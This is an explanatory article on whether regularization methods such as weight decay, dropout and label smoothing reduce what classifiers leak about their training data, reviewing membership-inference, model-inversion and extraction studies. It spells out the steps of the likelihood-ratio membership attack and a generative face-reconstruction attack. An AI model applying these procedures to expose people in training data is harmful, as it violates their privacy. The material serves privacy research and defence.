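# When regularization increases what a model reveals about its training data

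## What does a model reveal about its training data, and why was regularization expected to help?

Training adjusts a machine-learning model's parameters, often millions of numbers or more, until its outputs fit a set of examples called the training data. A model can fit those examples closely and still do much worse on new ones. Regularization is any change to training meant to improve performance on unseen data, such as a penalty on large parameters or random alterations to the training images. Training data often includes hospital records, purchases or private messages, and someone who can only query the finished model can sometimes learn something about them. Leakage here means whatever an attacker can learn about the training data from a model or its outputs. For years researchers expected regularization to reduce leakage as a side effect, because leakage and poor performance on new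 data seemed to have the same cause.

### How a classifier comes to overfit

Most research on leakage concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For each input, the network computes a number called a logit for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). Logits of 4, 1 and 0 for the classes cat, dog and horse give probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The probability assigned to a class is called the model's confidence in that class.

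Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. In the example, the loss is 0.07 if the picture shows a cat and 3.07 if it shows a dog. Each training step shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of records. Because the loss reaches zero only at a confidence of 1, training keeps raising the model's confidence on records that it already classifies correctly.

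A large enough network will eventually classify its whole training set correctly. A network overfits when it performs better on its training data than on unseen data, and the generalization gap is the size of that difference, in accuracy or in loss. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network classified every training image correctly and 60% of unseen images, a gap of 40 percentage points.

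### Three kinds of leakage

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues brought the attack to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). In their medical example, a hospital trains a model on patients with a particular disease, so learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals that the person has the disease. The attacker already has the record and learns only whether it was in the training set, but that can be the sensitive information.

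Model inversion reconstructs what a class in the training data looks like by optimizing inputs against the model. In a face-recognition system, each class is a person. *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack* (2020) describes how an attacker who knows only a name can approximate that person's face by searching for the image that maximizes the model's confidence in the name. The harm depends on what a class represents. When Shokri and colleagues inverted a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten broad classes such as truck and frog, they got blurry images that at best vaguely resembled an average truck and matched no training photograph.

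Extraction means making a generative model output training text word for word. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) did this to OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. The attackers prompted it with short strings from the public internet, then searched Google to see whether the output already existed, according to *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). The harm depends on how rare the text is, since a string found in thousands of documents may be a city's zip code, while one found in a single document may be somebody's phone number. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) take this distinction from the GPT-2 paper in *Memorization in deep learning*.

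The three attacks overlap in practice, since an attacker who extracts text can use membership inference to tell real training text from text the model made up. But they measure different things, and a change to training may make one attack more successful and another less successful.

### Measuring an attack

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines success at membership inference through a game. After a model is trained, a fair coin flip decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a fresh record from the same population, and the attacker guesses which it is. Membership advantage is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one. This equals the attack's true-positive rate (the share of members it calls members) minus its false-positive rate (the share of non-members it calls members). Random guessing gives 0 and a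 perfect attack gives 1.

Most attacks give each record a score, and the attacker calls a record a member if its score exceeds a chosen threshold. A stricter threshold lowers both rates. Plotting one rate against the other gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarizes all thresholds in one number, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

Advantage and AUC are both averages. Carlini and colleagues argue against using averages by comparing two hypothetical attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given user. Both are right equally often overall, but attack B is useless, while attack A completely exposes one user in a thousand.

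The same thing happens with real models. Carlini and colleagues trained a network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, using several regularizers, to 92% accuracy on unseen images. They then ran the simplest attack, which labels a record a member if its loss is low. On a pool with equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which an attacker would be most confident were members, it was right only 48% of the time. The images with the highest loss were all non-members, so the attack could confidently identify non-members but not members.

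They propose reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate (TPR at low FPR), which is the share of training records that an attack identifies while wrongly flagging only a small fraction of other records, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the simple loss attack identified no training records.

### Shadow models and the likelihood-ratio attack

Stronger attacks require knowing how a model behaves when it has trained on a given record and when it hasn't. Shokri and colleagues learned this from shadow models, which the attacker trains on data resembling the target's. The attacker therefore knows which records each shadow model trained on. Shokri and colleagues labeled each shadow model output "in" or "out", according to whether the record was in the training data, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. Against models that Google's and Amazon's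 commercial services had built from retail transactions, this classifier reached median accuracies of 94% and 74%, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing.

One weakness of the method is that it applies the same rule to every record of a class. Some images are so typical that any competent model classifies them confidently, so low loss on them is almost no evidence of membership. Low loss is evidence of membership for images that only a model trained on them would classify confidently.

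The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues builds a separate test for each record. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test at any fixed false-positive rate compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, here that the model trained on the record or that it did not. Nobody can compute the probability of an entire neural network under either hypothesis, so the attack instead uses a single number, the model's confidence in the record's true label.

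1. Train many shadow models (256 in most of the experiments) on random subsets of the data, so that half of them include the target record and half do not.
2. Query each shadow model on the record and note the probability p that it gives to the true class.
3. Rescale each probability to φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). Raw probabilities crowd against 0 and 1, while the rescaled values roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.
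4. Fit one normal curve to the values from the "in" models and another to the values from the "out" models. This takes two means and two variances.
5. Query the target model on the record, rescale its answer, and divide the height of the "in" curve at that value by the height of the "out" curve. Call the record a member if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the target model gives the true class a probability of 0.982 on each of two records, which rescales to 4, and every curve has a standard deviation of 1. For an unusual record, the "in" models might average 5 and the "out" models 1. The ratio is then e^4, or about 55, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easy record, the "in" models might average 6 and the "out" models 5. The ratio is then e^(−1.5), or about 0.22, which is evidence against membership. An attack with one threshold for all records would reach the same conclusion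 about both.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 model's training images and 27.6% of the CIFAR-100 model's, while the loss attack identified none in either case. On CIFAR-10, though, LiRA's accuracy on a balanced pool was 63.8% and the loss attack's was 59.4%, so average accuracy alone would not show most of the improvement. Unusual records are most at risk. When Carlini and colleagues added deliberately mislabeled images to a training set, those images were far easier to detect than ordinary ones.

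Most of the attack's computation goes into training the shadow models. An "offline" version needs less because it trains only "out" models, ahead of time, and measures how surprising the target's confidence would be for a non-member. At the 0.1% false-positive rate, it found at most a fifth fewer true positives than the full attack. Newer attacks do better when the attacker can train only a few shadow models, but *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) still treats LiRA as the strongest available attack once the attacker has more than about 128.

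### Ceilings and floors

A successful attack proves that a model leaks at least as much information as the attack obtains, but a failed attack proves much less because a better one may exist. Attacks therefore give lower bounds on leakage, and an upper bound requires another method.

Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee about the training procedure. In its simplest form, it requires that replacing any single record changes the probability of any set of possible resulting models by a factor of at most e^ε. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget is stricter. For any membership inference attacker, the guarantee applies to the set of models on which that attacker would answer "member", so the attacker's true-positive rate is at most e^ε times its false-positive rate. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attacker can identify more than about 0.27% of the training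 records. Yeom and colleagues also prove that membership advantage cannot exceed e^ε − 1. This bound is informative for small budgets (0.105 at ε = 0.1) but not at ε = 1, where it is greater than 1.

The usual way to get such a guarantee for a neural network is to limit how far any one record can move the parameters at each training step and then add random noise. This slows training and makes the model less accurate. A regularizer that reduced leakage while improving accuracy would be far more attractive, and there were good reasons to think ordinary regularizers did both.

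### The overfitting account

Shokri and colleagues took the hopeful view that, on overfitting, "machine learning research and privacy research have similar objectives". Their attack exploits differences between a model's behavior on training records and on other records, and overfitting is a large source of such differences. Anything that reduces overfitting should therefore help both the model's users and the people in its training data.

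One test of this idea used an L2 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss and so discourages large parameters. The model sorted shoppers into 100 purchasing styles.

| Penalty strength λ | Accuracy on unseen data | Attack accuracy (guessing = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 0.0001 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

As λ rose to 0.001, the model improved and the attack weakened. At λ = 0.01 the attack was close to guessing, but the model was worse than it was without the penalty. A model trained on Texas hospital stays showed the same pattern, but its accuracy fell more steeply at the end. The penalty that brought the attack down to 0.52 also cut the model's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.35.

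Yeom and colleagues gave the account a mathematical form. Suppose that a model's loss on any record lies between 0 and some maximum B. Their attacker looks up the model's loss on the record and answers "non-member" with probability loss/B, and otherwise "member". For records from the training set, the chance of answering "member" is 1 minus the average training loss over B, and this is the true-positive rate. For fresh records it is 1 minus the average loss on unseen data over B, which is the false-positive rate. Subtracting the second from the first gives

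advantage = (average loss on unseen data − average loss on training data) / B.

The numerator is the generalization gap. If the loss is 0 for a correct classification and 1 for a mistake, then B is 1 and the attack reduces to a crude rule that labels every correctly classified record a member. Its advantage equals the gap between training and test accuracy.

If a model has 98% accuracy on its training data and 85% on unseen data, the rule correctly labels 98% of members and wrongly labels 85% of non-members as members, for an advantage of 0.13. On a pool with equal numbers of members and non-members, it is right 56.5% of the time. An attacker with no shadow models or special skill can therefore infer membership to some extent from any overfitted classifier. A similar rule, which compares a record's loss with the average training loss, needs only one query and performed nearly as well as Shokri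 and colleagues' attack. On CIFAR-10, 69% of the records this rule labeled as members were members, against 72–74% for the shadow-model attack.

By 2020, *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş, 2020) could treat it as the field's standing conjecture that regularization may be a practical defense because it discourages the overfitting that enables membership inference. In newer work that supports this conjecture, Jebreel and Sánchez found that combining data augmentation, weight decay and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) substantially weakened LiRA without reducing accuracy.

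The conjecture does not follow from Yeom and colleagues' equation, however, because the equation gives the advantage of only one attack. A large gap guarantees that this attack works, so the gap is a lower bound on leakage, but a small gap guarantees only that this attack fails. For example, a model might classify every record correctly, inside and outside its training set, but with a typical confidence of 0.999 on the training records and 0.95 on the others. The attack fails because the accuracy gap is zero, but the confidences could still help an attacker infer which records were in the training set. A regularizer could close the accuracy gap and leave the difference in confidence unchanged, or even widen it.

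Yeom and colleagues proved that a model can leak information about its training data without overfitting. Their training procedure uses a secret key to derive extra records from the real ones and adds them to the training set. Anyone with the key can then query the model to infer which records were in the original data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the larger models had a generalization gap below 2 points, yet an attacker with the key achieved an advantage above 0.9. The trainer must collude with the attacker, so this result is not evidence about ordinary training, but it rules out any general theorem that a model with a small gap must be safe.

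Early results from ordinary training also showed that a smaller generalization gap does not always mean less leakage. Shokri and colleagues attacked a Google model that had a smaller gap than one of the Amazon models (34 points against 50) and was more accurate on unseen data, yet leaked more. Carlini and colleagues later compared the gap with LiRA's success across many CIFAR-10 models. Models with larger gaps tended to be more exposed, but some pairs with identical gaps differed a hundredfold in the share of training records that the attack could identify at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Models that were more accurate on unseen data were easier to attack.

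## Do the regularizers that improve accuracy also reduce leakage?

The overfitting account predicts that a regularizer that raises accuracy on unseen data should also reduce leakage. The direct test is to train the same model with and without each regularizer and attack every version. Kaya and colleagues did this with eight regularizers on three sets of small images: Fashion-MNIST (grayscale pictures of clothes in ten classes), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used convolutional networks, a standard design for images, with four to nine layers. The regularizers change four different parts of training:

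- Labels: label smoothing trains on targets that give the true class slightly less than probability 1 and share the rest among all classes. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. Higher temperatures give flatter probabilities.
- Images: Gaussian noise adds random values to the pixels. Random cropping pads each image and cuts out a piece at a random position.
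- Network: besides ordinary dropout, they tested spatial dropout, which switches off whole feature maps, the grids of values that a convolutional layer produces.
- Optimization: weight decay is another name for the L2 penalty. Early stopping ends training after fewer passes over the data.

Kaya and colleagues ran two attacks on each model. The loss attack, from Yeom and colleagues, compares a record's loss with the average training loss. The learned attack, which Salem and colleagues published in 2018, trains a classifier on records whose membership is known to tell members from non-members by the whole list of probabilities that the model outputs.

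Without regularization, the harder the task, the more the model leaked. Advantage appears here as a percentage.

| Measure | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen images | 92.6% | 81.9% | 57.3% |
| Loss attack's advantage | 9.6% | 35.8% | 68.9% |
| Learned attack's advantage | 8.3% | 18.5% | 49.9% |

Kaya and colleagues then tuned the strength of each regularizer under three scenarios. In the first, they chose the most accurate setting, as a developer with no interest in privacy would. In the other two, they chose the setting that most weakened the loss attack while losing less than 5% or less than 15% of the baseline's accuracy.

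### Two attacks that disagree

The figures below are changes relative to the baseline model for the most accurate settings on CIFAR-10. For example, weight decay's +35.7% means that the learned attack's advantage rose from 18.5% to about 25.1%.

| Regularizer | Accuracy | Loss attack's advantage | Learned attack's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | +3.5% | −48.6% | −31.9% |
| Distillation | +1.3% | −50.3% | +13.5% |
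| Label smoothing | +1.2% | −31.0% | +33.5% |
| Weight decay | +1.0% | −17.0% | +35.7% |
| Spatial dropout | +0.6% | −20.4% | +23.2% |
| Early stopping | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise | −1.0% | −0.1% | +9.2% |
| Dropout | −1.9% | −8.7% | +3.2% |

The loss attack weakened under seven of the eight regularizers. The eighth, early stopping, changed nothing because the full 30 passes gave the best accuracy. The learned attack grew stronger under six of the eight. Only random cropping improved accuracy and weakened both attacks. Someone who had run only the loss attack would have concluded that almost all of the regularizers help privacy.

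Some of these increases are small. Dropout's +3.2% is about 0.6 percentage points of advantage, and the tables give no error bars, so it may be chance. The larger increases in the learned attack's advantage show that the model's outputs became more informative in some respect, but not that the model leaked more overall. A model leaks at least as much as the better of the two attacks obtains, and on CIFAR-10 the loss attack started out almost twice as strong as the learned one. Label smoothing brought both to an advantage of about 24.7%, well below the loss attack's original 35.8%. None of the other regularizers on CIFAR-10 made the better attack stronger than it had been, either.

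On CIFAR-100, label smoothing made the model leak more by this standard. It raised accuracy by 5.9%, to about 60.7%, the largest gain of any regularizer. The learned attack's advantage rose by 58.7%, to about 79%, higher than either attack had reached on the baseline. On Fashion-MNIST, label smoothing also raised accuracy slightly and increased the better attack's advantage from 9.6% to about 11.2%. Kaya and colleagues also found that the learned attack gained most from label smoothing where smoothing narrowed the generalization gap most, the opposite of what the overfitting account predicts. They suspected that a smoothed model spreads its probabilities more evenly on training images than on new ones.

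### What protection costs

Strong regularization protects against both attacks but usually lowers accuracy. At the most accurate settings, the eight regularizers cut the loss attack's advantage by an average of 40% on Fashion-MNIST, 22% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. When Kaya and colleagues accepted an accuracy loss of up to 5%, the average reductions were 82%, 44% and 35%. Accepting a loss of up to 15% raised them to 91%, 70% and 41%, so the larger loss gave little further protection on CIFAR-100.

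The methods differed much more than the averages suggest. With a 5% allowance on CIFAR-100, random cropping cut the loss attack's advantage by 79.8% and the learned attack's by 87.6%. Distillation cut them by 68.6% and 99.4%. Dropout, which earlier researchers had recommended as a defense, cut them by only 7.8% and 9.4%. Weight decay did worse. A developer who tuned it against the loss attack alone would have chosen a setting that lowered accuracy by 2.4% and raised the learned attack's advantage by 26.6%.

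Strengthening one regularizer has diminishing returns. Doubling the distillation temperature from 50 to 100 barely changed the reduction in the loss attack on CIFAR-100 (68.6% against 68.8%). Combining distillation at temperature 50 with random cropping raised the reduction to 93.1% but reduced accuracy by 10.1%. Combining distillation with weight decay, however, lost almost half the model's accuracy.

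Kaya and colleagues also trained Fashion-MNIST models with differential privacy. A strict privacy budget of about 0.15 cut the loss attack's advantage by 92.7% and accuracy by 16.7%, while heavy random cropping eliminated the advantage and cut accuracy by 9.9%. Cropping therefore gave the better trade-off against these two attacks. But the differential privacy guarantee also covers attacks nobody has tried, and a distance-based metric in the same paper could still detect differences between training and test images in some models on which both attacks had failed.

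*When Does Data Augmentation Help With Membership Inference Attacks?* (Kaya and Dumitras, 2021), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, reached similar conclusions with seven regularizers. Tuning them for accuracy did not reduce the risk, and protecting against the attacks lowered accuracy. Heavy augmentation affected the attacks much as shorter training did, which suggests that some of its protection comes from fitting the training data less.

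### Do later comparisons agree?

Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, compared a similar set of defenses on CIFAR-10 and Purchase-100, the retail records that Shokri and colleagues used. The CIFAR-10 model was DenseNet-12, a convolutional network with about 770,000 parameters. The table gives accuracy on unseen data and the AUC of the attacks, where 50% is no better than guessing.

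| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUC | Purchase-100 accuracy | Purchase-100 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 87.91% | 60.27% | 87.54% | 57.27% |
| Early stopping | 87.93% | 60.21% | 89.58% | 55.07% |
| L2 penalty, λ = 0.0005 | 91.46% | 57.11% | 89.34% | 53.25% |
| L2 penalty, λ = 0.001 | 89.61% | 58.07% | 88.37% | 52.22% |
| L2 penalty, λ = 0.005 | 59.71% | 50.06% | 76.16% | 50.92% |
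| λ = 0.0005 and 25% dropout | 91.78% | 56.00% | 87.14% | 51.87% |
| λ = 0.0005 and 50% dropout | 84.89% | 53.61% | 84.45% | 51.44% |
| Label smoothing | 86.47% | 67.33% | 88.52% | 59.43% |
| Differential privacy | 59.55% | 50.00% | 61.21% | 50.36% |

Much of this table supports the overfitting explanation. A moderate penalty raised accuracy and weakened the attacks on both datasets, and adding 25% dropout on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy and weakened the attacks a little more. Label smoothing had the highest attack AUC in both columns. On Purchase-100 it raised accuracy by a point but also increased leakage. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy, so it failed there as both a regularizer and a defense. It widened the gap between training and test accuracy by only about 1.5 points, yet the attacker's advantage rose from 22% to 37%.

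The strongest penalty reduced the CIFAR-10 attack to chance, but test accuracy fell to about 60%. Differential privacy with a privacy budget of 4.95 gave almost the same accuracy and the same protection against these attacks, along with a privacy guarantee. The effect of a given penalty strength also varies between models. Jebreel and Sánchez applied weight decay of 0.005 to a different CIFAR-10 network and kept 92.2% accuracy.

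Khalil and colleagues used attacks based on loss and on entropy (how spread out the model's probabilities are), with one threshold for all records. In *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with the likelihood-ratio attack, which is much better at identifying individual members. Their baseline already included random cropping and flipping, as most image training does. They measured the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

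Label smoothing cut the share of training images that the attack could identify on CIFAR-10 from 8.20% to 5.22%, but raised it on CIFAR-100 from 34.17% to 39.21%. The CIFAR-10 result contradicts Kaya and Dumitras's finding that label smoothing "consistently amplifies the risk". Under a simpler attack based on the model's confidence, smoothing had made both models easier to attack. Distillation improved accuracy and reduced leakage on both datasets. DisturbLabel, a crude method that randomly gives some training images a wrong label, reduced the share most on CIFAR-100, to 19.53%, and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Noise, color changes and masking out a patch of each image changed the attack's result by about half a point at most.

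Across the methods that Li and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10, the generalization gap correlated weakly with the likelihood-ratio attack's success (0.22) and more strongly with the confidence attack's (0.71). Much of the earlier evidence linking leakage to overfitting may therefore reflect researchers' use of attacks that depend on the gap.

### Accuracy is a poor guide near its peak

Several other comparisons are more favorable to regularization. In *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022), 25% dropout with an L2 penalty raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than 4% and cut the attacker's advantage from 0.642 to 0.099. *On the utility and protection of optimization with differential privacy* (Lomurno and Matteucci, 2022) tested both model inversion and membership inference and found that dropout and L2 penalties often protected better than differentially private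 training. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) ranks data augmentation above the other defenses it compares, even when the attacker queries the model with augmented images.

These results are compatible with those of Kaya and colleagues, because choosing a regularizer for accuracy alone differs from choosing one for both accuracy and privacy. Jebreel and Sánchez varied the training recipe of a CIFAR-10 network and ran the likelihood-ratio attack on each version. Their most accurate recipe reached 93.76% and let the attack identify 5.93% of training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Another recipe, with heavier augmentation, was almost as accurate, at 93.69%, but exposed only 1.87% of the images, about a third as many. Raising weight decay from 0.00005 to 0.0005, still a low strength, increased accuracy from 92.56% to 93.76% and leakage from 4.77% to 5.93%.

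Kaya and colleagues report a similar case for spatial dropout on CIFAR-10. The most accurate setting raised accuracy by 0.6% and the learned attack's advantage by 23.2%. A stronger setting lowered accuracy by 0.6% and the advantage by 36.2%. A developer looking only at accuracy would have little reason to prefer either setting and could not tell that one leaks far more.

### What small image models can show

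Small models are useful here mainly because they train quickly. Jebreel and Sánchez needed about 7 minutes to train one CIFAR-10 network and 29 hours to train all 256 shadow models on a single graphics card. Researchers can therefore change one regularizer at a time and run the strongest attacks against every version, which would take too long with a model that needs months to train. Small models can also provide counterexamples to general rules. Label smoothing on CIFAR-100 improved accuracy but increased leakage under two different kinds of attack, which disproves the rule that whatever improves generalization improves privacy.

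The size of these effects is much less likely to carry over to large language models. The networks in these experiments trained dozens of times on tens of thousands of images, often until they classified every one correctly. A large language model trains on far more data, usually repeats much less of it, and predicts the next token from a vocabulary of many thousands instead of choosing among ten or a hundred classes. Its developers may also use regularizers at strengths that nobody has tested on CIFAR. Khalil and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to text or to large language models, and Jebreel and Sánchez say that larger generative systems may behave differently. Even among small models, the effect of label smoothing changed direction between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have the same number of images at the same resolution.

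## Why does label smoothing help attackers?

Label smoothing, introduced in 2016, often improves accuracy. *MaxSup* (2025) describes it as a mainstay of image recognition and machine translation, and *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) applies it to language models. But it also made several of the membership inference attacks described above more successful, and it makes model inversion easier. It helps both kinds of attack because it sets an exact target for the probability of every class, including the wrong ones.

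### What smoothing changes in training

An ordinary training label, called a hard label, is a list with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. Label smoothing mixes this list with an even spread over all the classes:

y′ = (1 − α)·y + α/K

Here y is the hard label, K is the number of classes and α is the smoothing factor, often 0.1. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target for the true class is 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91, and the target for each wrong class is 0.01.

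With a hard label, the cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the true class. If a model gives the true class 0.91, the loss is the same whether the remaining 0.09 goes to one wrong class or is split equally among all nine. Label smoothing adds a loss term for each wrong class, so the split also affects the loss. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the true class exactly 0.91 and each wrong class 0.01.

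*Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) works out how label smoothing changes each training step. A step moves each logit in proportion to the difference between the target for that class and the model's current probability. With a hard label, the true class's probability never reaches 1, so training always raises its logit. With smoothing, training raises that logit only until the probability reaches 0.91, and lowers it if the probability goes higher. It also raises the logit of any wrong class whose probability falls below 0.01. When the model meets the targets, the true class's logit exceeds every other logit by the same amount, log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5.

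### Membership shows in the wrong classes

A large network can fit the smoothed labels of its training records closely, giving the wrong classes nearly equal probabilities. On other records, those probabilities are uneven, because a photograph of a cat looks more like a dog than like a truck.

Suppose that a model with ten classes and α = 0.1 gives these outputs for two photographs:

| | True class | Most similar wrong class | Each of the other eight | Loss on the true class | Distance from the smoothed target |
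|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training record | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.094 | 0 |
| Unseen record | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.094 | 0.08 |

The last column adds up how far each wrong class's probability is from 0.01. For the unseen record, that is 0.04 for the most similar class and 0.005 for each of the other eight. An attack can tell the two records apart using the whole list of probabilities, but not using only the loss on the true class. The attacker doesn't need to know α, because a classifier trained on the outputs of shadow models trained with label smoothing can learn the pattern.

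Attacks based on entropy usually assume that a model's probabilities are less spread out (lower entropy) on training records, because the model is more confident on them. In this example the training record has the higher entropy, 0.50 against 0.45, so an attacker who relied on that assumption would pick the wrong record.

Kaya and Dumitras traced the extra risk from smoothing to the probabilities of the wrong classes, which in their experiments were more uniform on training records than on others. Kaya and colleagues had suspected this a year earlier. *Membership-Doctor* gives the same explanation after a larger test, with nine attacks, six image datasets and four network designs. Smoothing strengthened the best available attack on almost every dataset. On CIFAR-100, it raised that attack's accuracy from 97.6% to 98.8%, halving the number of wrong guesses.

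However, the setup was extreme. Each model trained on only 10,000 images, and the unsmoothed CIFAR-100 models classified all of these correctly but only about a third of unseen ones. The default smoothing was also very strong, with a target of 0.2 for the true class and the other 0.8 shared among the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 62.9%. The experiment is good evidence that smoothing can increase leakage, but it is a poor guide to how much a typical α of 0.1 would add.

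*Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) reports that label smoothing also increased leakage on Texas100, a tabular dataset of hospital stays, where it raised an attack's true-positive rate from 3.87% to 5.61%. HAMP, the defense proposed in the same paper, also trains on softened labels, but these have on average about nine times the entropy of smoothed labels, and its models leaked much less. The paper attributes this partly to the higher entropy, but higher entropy alone can't explain it, since the very soft labels in *Membership-Doctor* increased leakage.

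Leakage must eventually fall as α approaches 1, because at α = 1 every record has the same target and the model learns nothing. In the 2020 comparison, α = 0.99 reduced the learned attack on CIFAR-10 to guessing, but the model lost a tenth of its accuracy and the loss attack kept more than half of its advantage.

Label smoothing weakened the likelihood-ratio attack on CIFAR-10 but strengthened it on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues found that smoothing also strengthened it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On CIFAR-10, the share of training images that the attack identified at a false-positive rate of 0.001% fell from 2.45% to 0.14%. The attack uses only the probability of the true class, so it can't detect how smoothing evens out the probabilities of the other classes. The CIFAR-10 result therefore doesn't show that those probabilities reveal nothing about the training data, and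 the attack's improvement on CIFAR-100 must have a cause other than this evening-out.

One plausible cause is that smoothing caps the model's confidence. The CIFAR-100 models misclassified 28% of unseen images, while their training images were probably all close to the cap, which would make the two easier to separate. The CIFAR-10 models classified 93% of unseen images correctly, so most unseen images probably came nearly as close to the cap as the training images and would be harder to tell apart from them. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. A likelihood-ratio test on the whole list of probabilities would better measure what a smoothed model leaks.

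An attacker who sees only the model's top answer cannot use its scores for the wrong classes, so how much this signal matters in practice depends partly on what the service returns.

### How a generative inversion attack works

Smoothing also helps attackers with model inversion. The simplest such attack on a face-recognition model changes an image's pixels, step by step, to raise the model's confidence in a chosen person. Against deep networks this usually fails, because the search finds an image that the model classifies with high confidence but a human can't recognize.

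Newer attacks prevent this by searching only among realistic images. They use a generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. After training on public photographs of faces, the generator produces a plausible face from almost any latent vector. The attacker then searches for a latent vector whose face the target model classifies as the chosen person.

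Struppek and colleagues mainly used Plug & Play, an attack their group published in 2022. It has three stages. The numbers below are for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs.

1. Sampling: generate faces from a pool of 5,000 random latent vectors. For each person, keep the 200 whose faces get the highest confidence from the target model, averaged over slightly altered copies of each image.
2. Optimization: feed each face to the target model, compute a loss that falls as the model becomes more confident in the chosen person, and adjust the latent vector to reduce it. Repeat this for 70 steps.
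3. Selection: crop and flip each resulting face in 100 random ways, and keep the 50 faces on which the model stays most confident.

The second stage changes the image in the direction given by the gradient, and computing the gradient requires the model's parameters. The attack is therefore mainly a threat from someone who has a copy of the model. The attacker doesn't need to have photographs of the people in the training set or know who they are.

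### Why smoothing makes inversion easier

Struppek and colleagues first illustrate the effect with a small network that sorts points on a plane into three classes. Their simplified attack starts from a point in one class and moves it until the network assigns more than 95% confidence to a different, target class. Against a network trained on hard labels, the attack took 763 steps and ended 3.23 units from the nearest training point of the target class. Against a network trained with label smoothing at α = 0.05, it took 3,113 steps but ended 0.65 units away.

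The hard-label network was highly confident across most of the plane, even far from any data, so the attack could succeed almost anywhere. The smoothed network was highly confident only near its training points, so the attack had to move close to them to reach 95% confidence. When Struppek and colleagues ran every attack for 5,000 steps instead of stopping at 95%, attacks on the smoothed network still ended closer to the data than attacks on the hard-label network.

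They then attacked face-recognition models trained on two sets of celebrity photographs, with 1,000 people from CelebA and 530 from FaceScrub. To score the attack, they trained a separate classifier on the same photographs and counted how often it identified the reconstructed face as the right person. They also used a face-similarity network to measure the distance between each reconstruction and the most similar training photograph, where a lower distance means a closer likeness.

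| Training | CelebA: accuracy on unseen photographs | CelebA: attack accuracy | CelebA: distance | FaceScrub: accuracy on unseen photographs | FaceScrub: attack accuracy | FaceScrub: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 87.1% | 81.8% | 0.74 | 94.9% | 94.3% | 0.71 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 95.1% | 92.9% | 0.61 | 97.4% | 95.2% | 0.63 |
| Negative smoothing, α = −0.05 | 83.6% | 26.4% | 1.04 | 91.5% | 14.3% | 1.23 |

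On CelebA, smoothing raised both the model's accuracy and the attack's accuracy by many points, and the same happened with two other network designs. On FaceScrub, the attack on the hard-label model was already near its maximum accuracy. With one of the other designs, smoothing slightly lowered the attack's accuracy on FaceScrub, from 96.1% to 94.9%, but the reconstructions still became closer to the training photographs.

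The effect was larger when the model had fewer photographs to learn from. With ten photographs of each person from CelebA, smoothing raised the attack's accuracy from 36.3% to 60.4%. Smoothing also helped other attacks, raising the success rate in six of seven tests on a smaller model trained on low-resolution CelebA images. The success rate rose from 43.6% to 68.9% for one attack that uses the model's parameters, and from 52% to 65% for one that uses only its output probabilities.

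These results are harder to interpret because the smoothed models were also better at recognizing faces. With ten photographs per person, for example, smoothing raised recognition accuracy from 58.9% to 79.0%. A model that has learned a face well can reveal more about it, whatever the training method.

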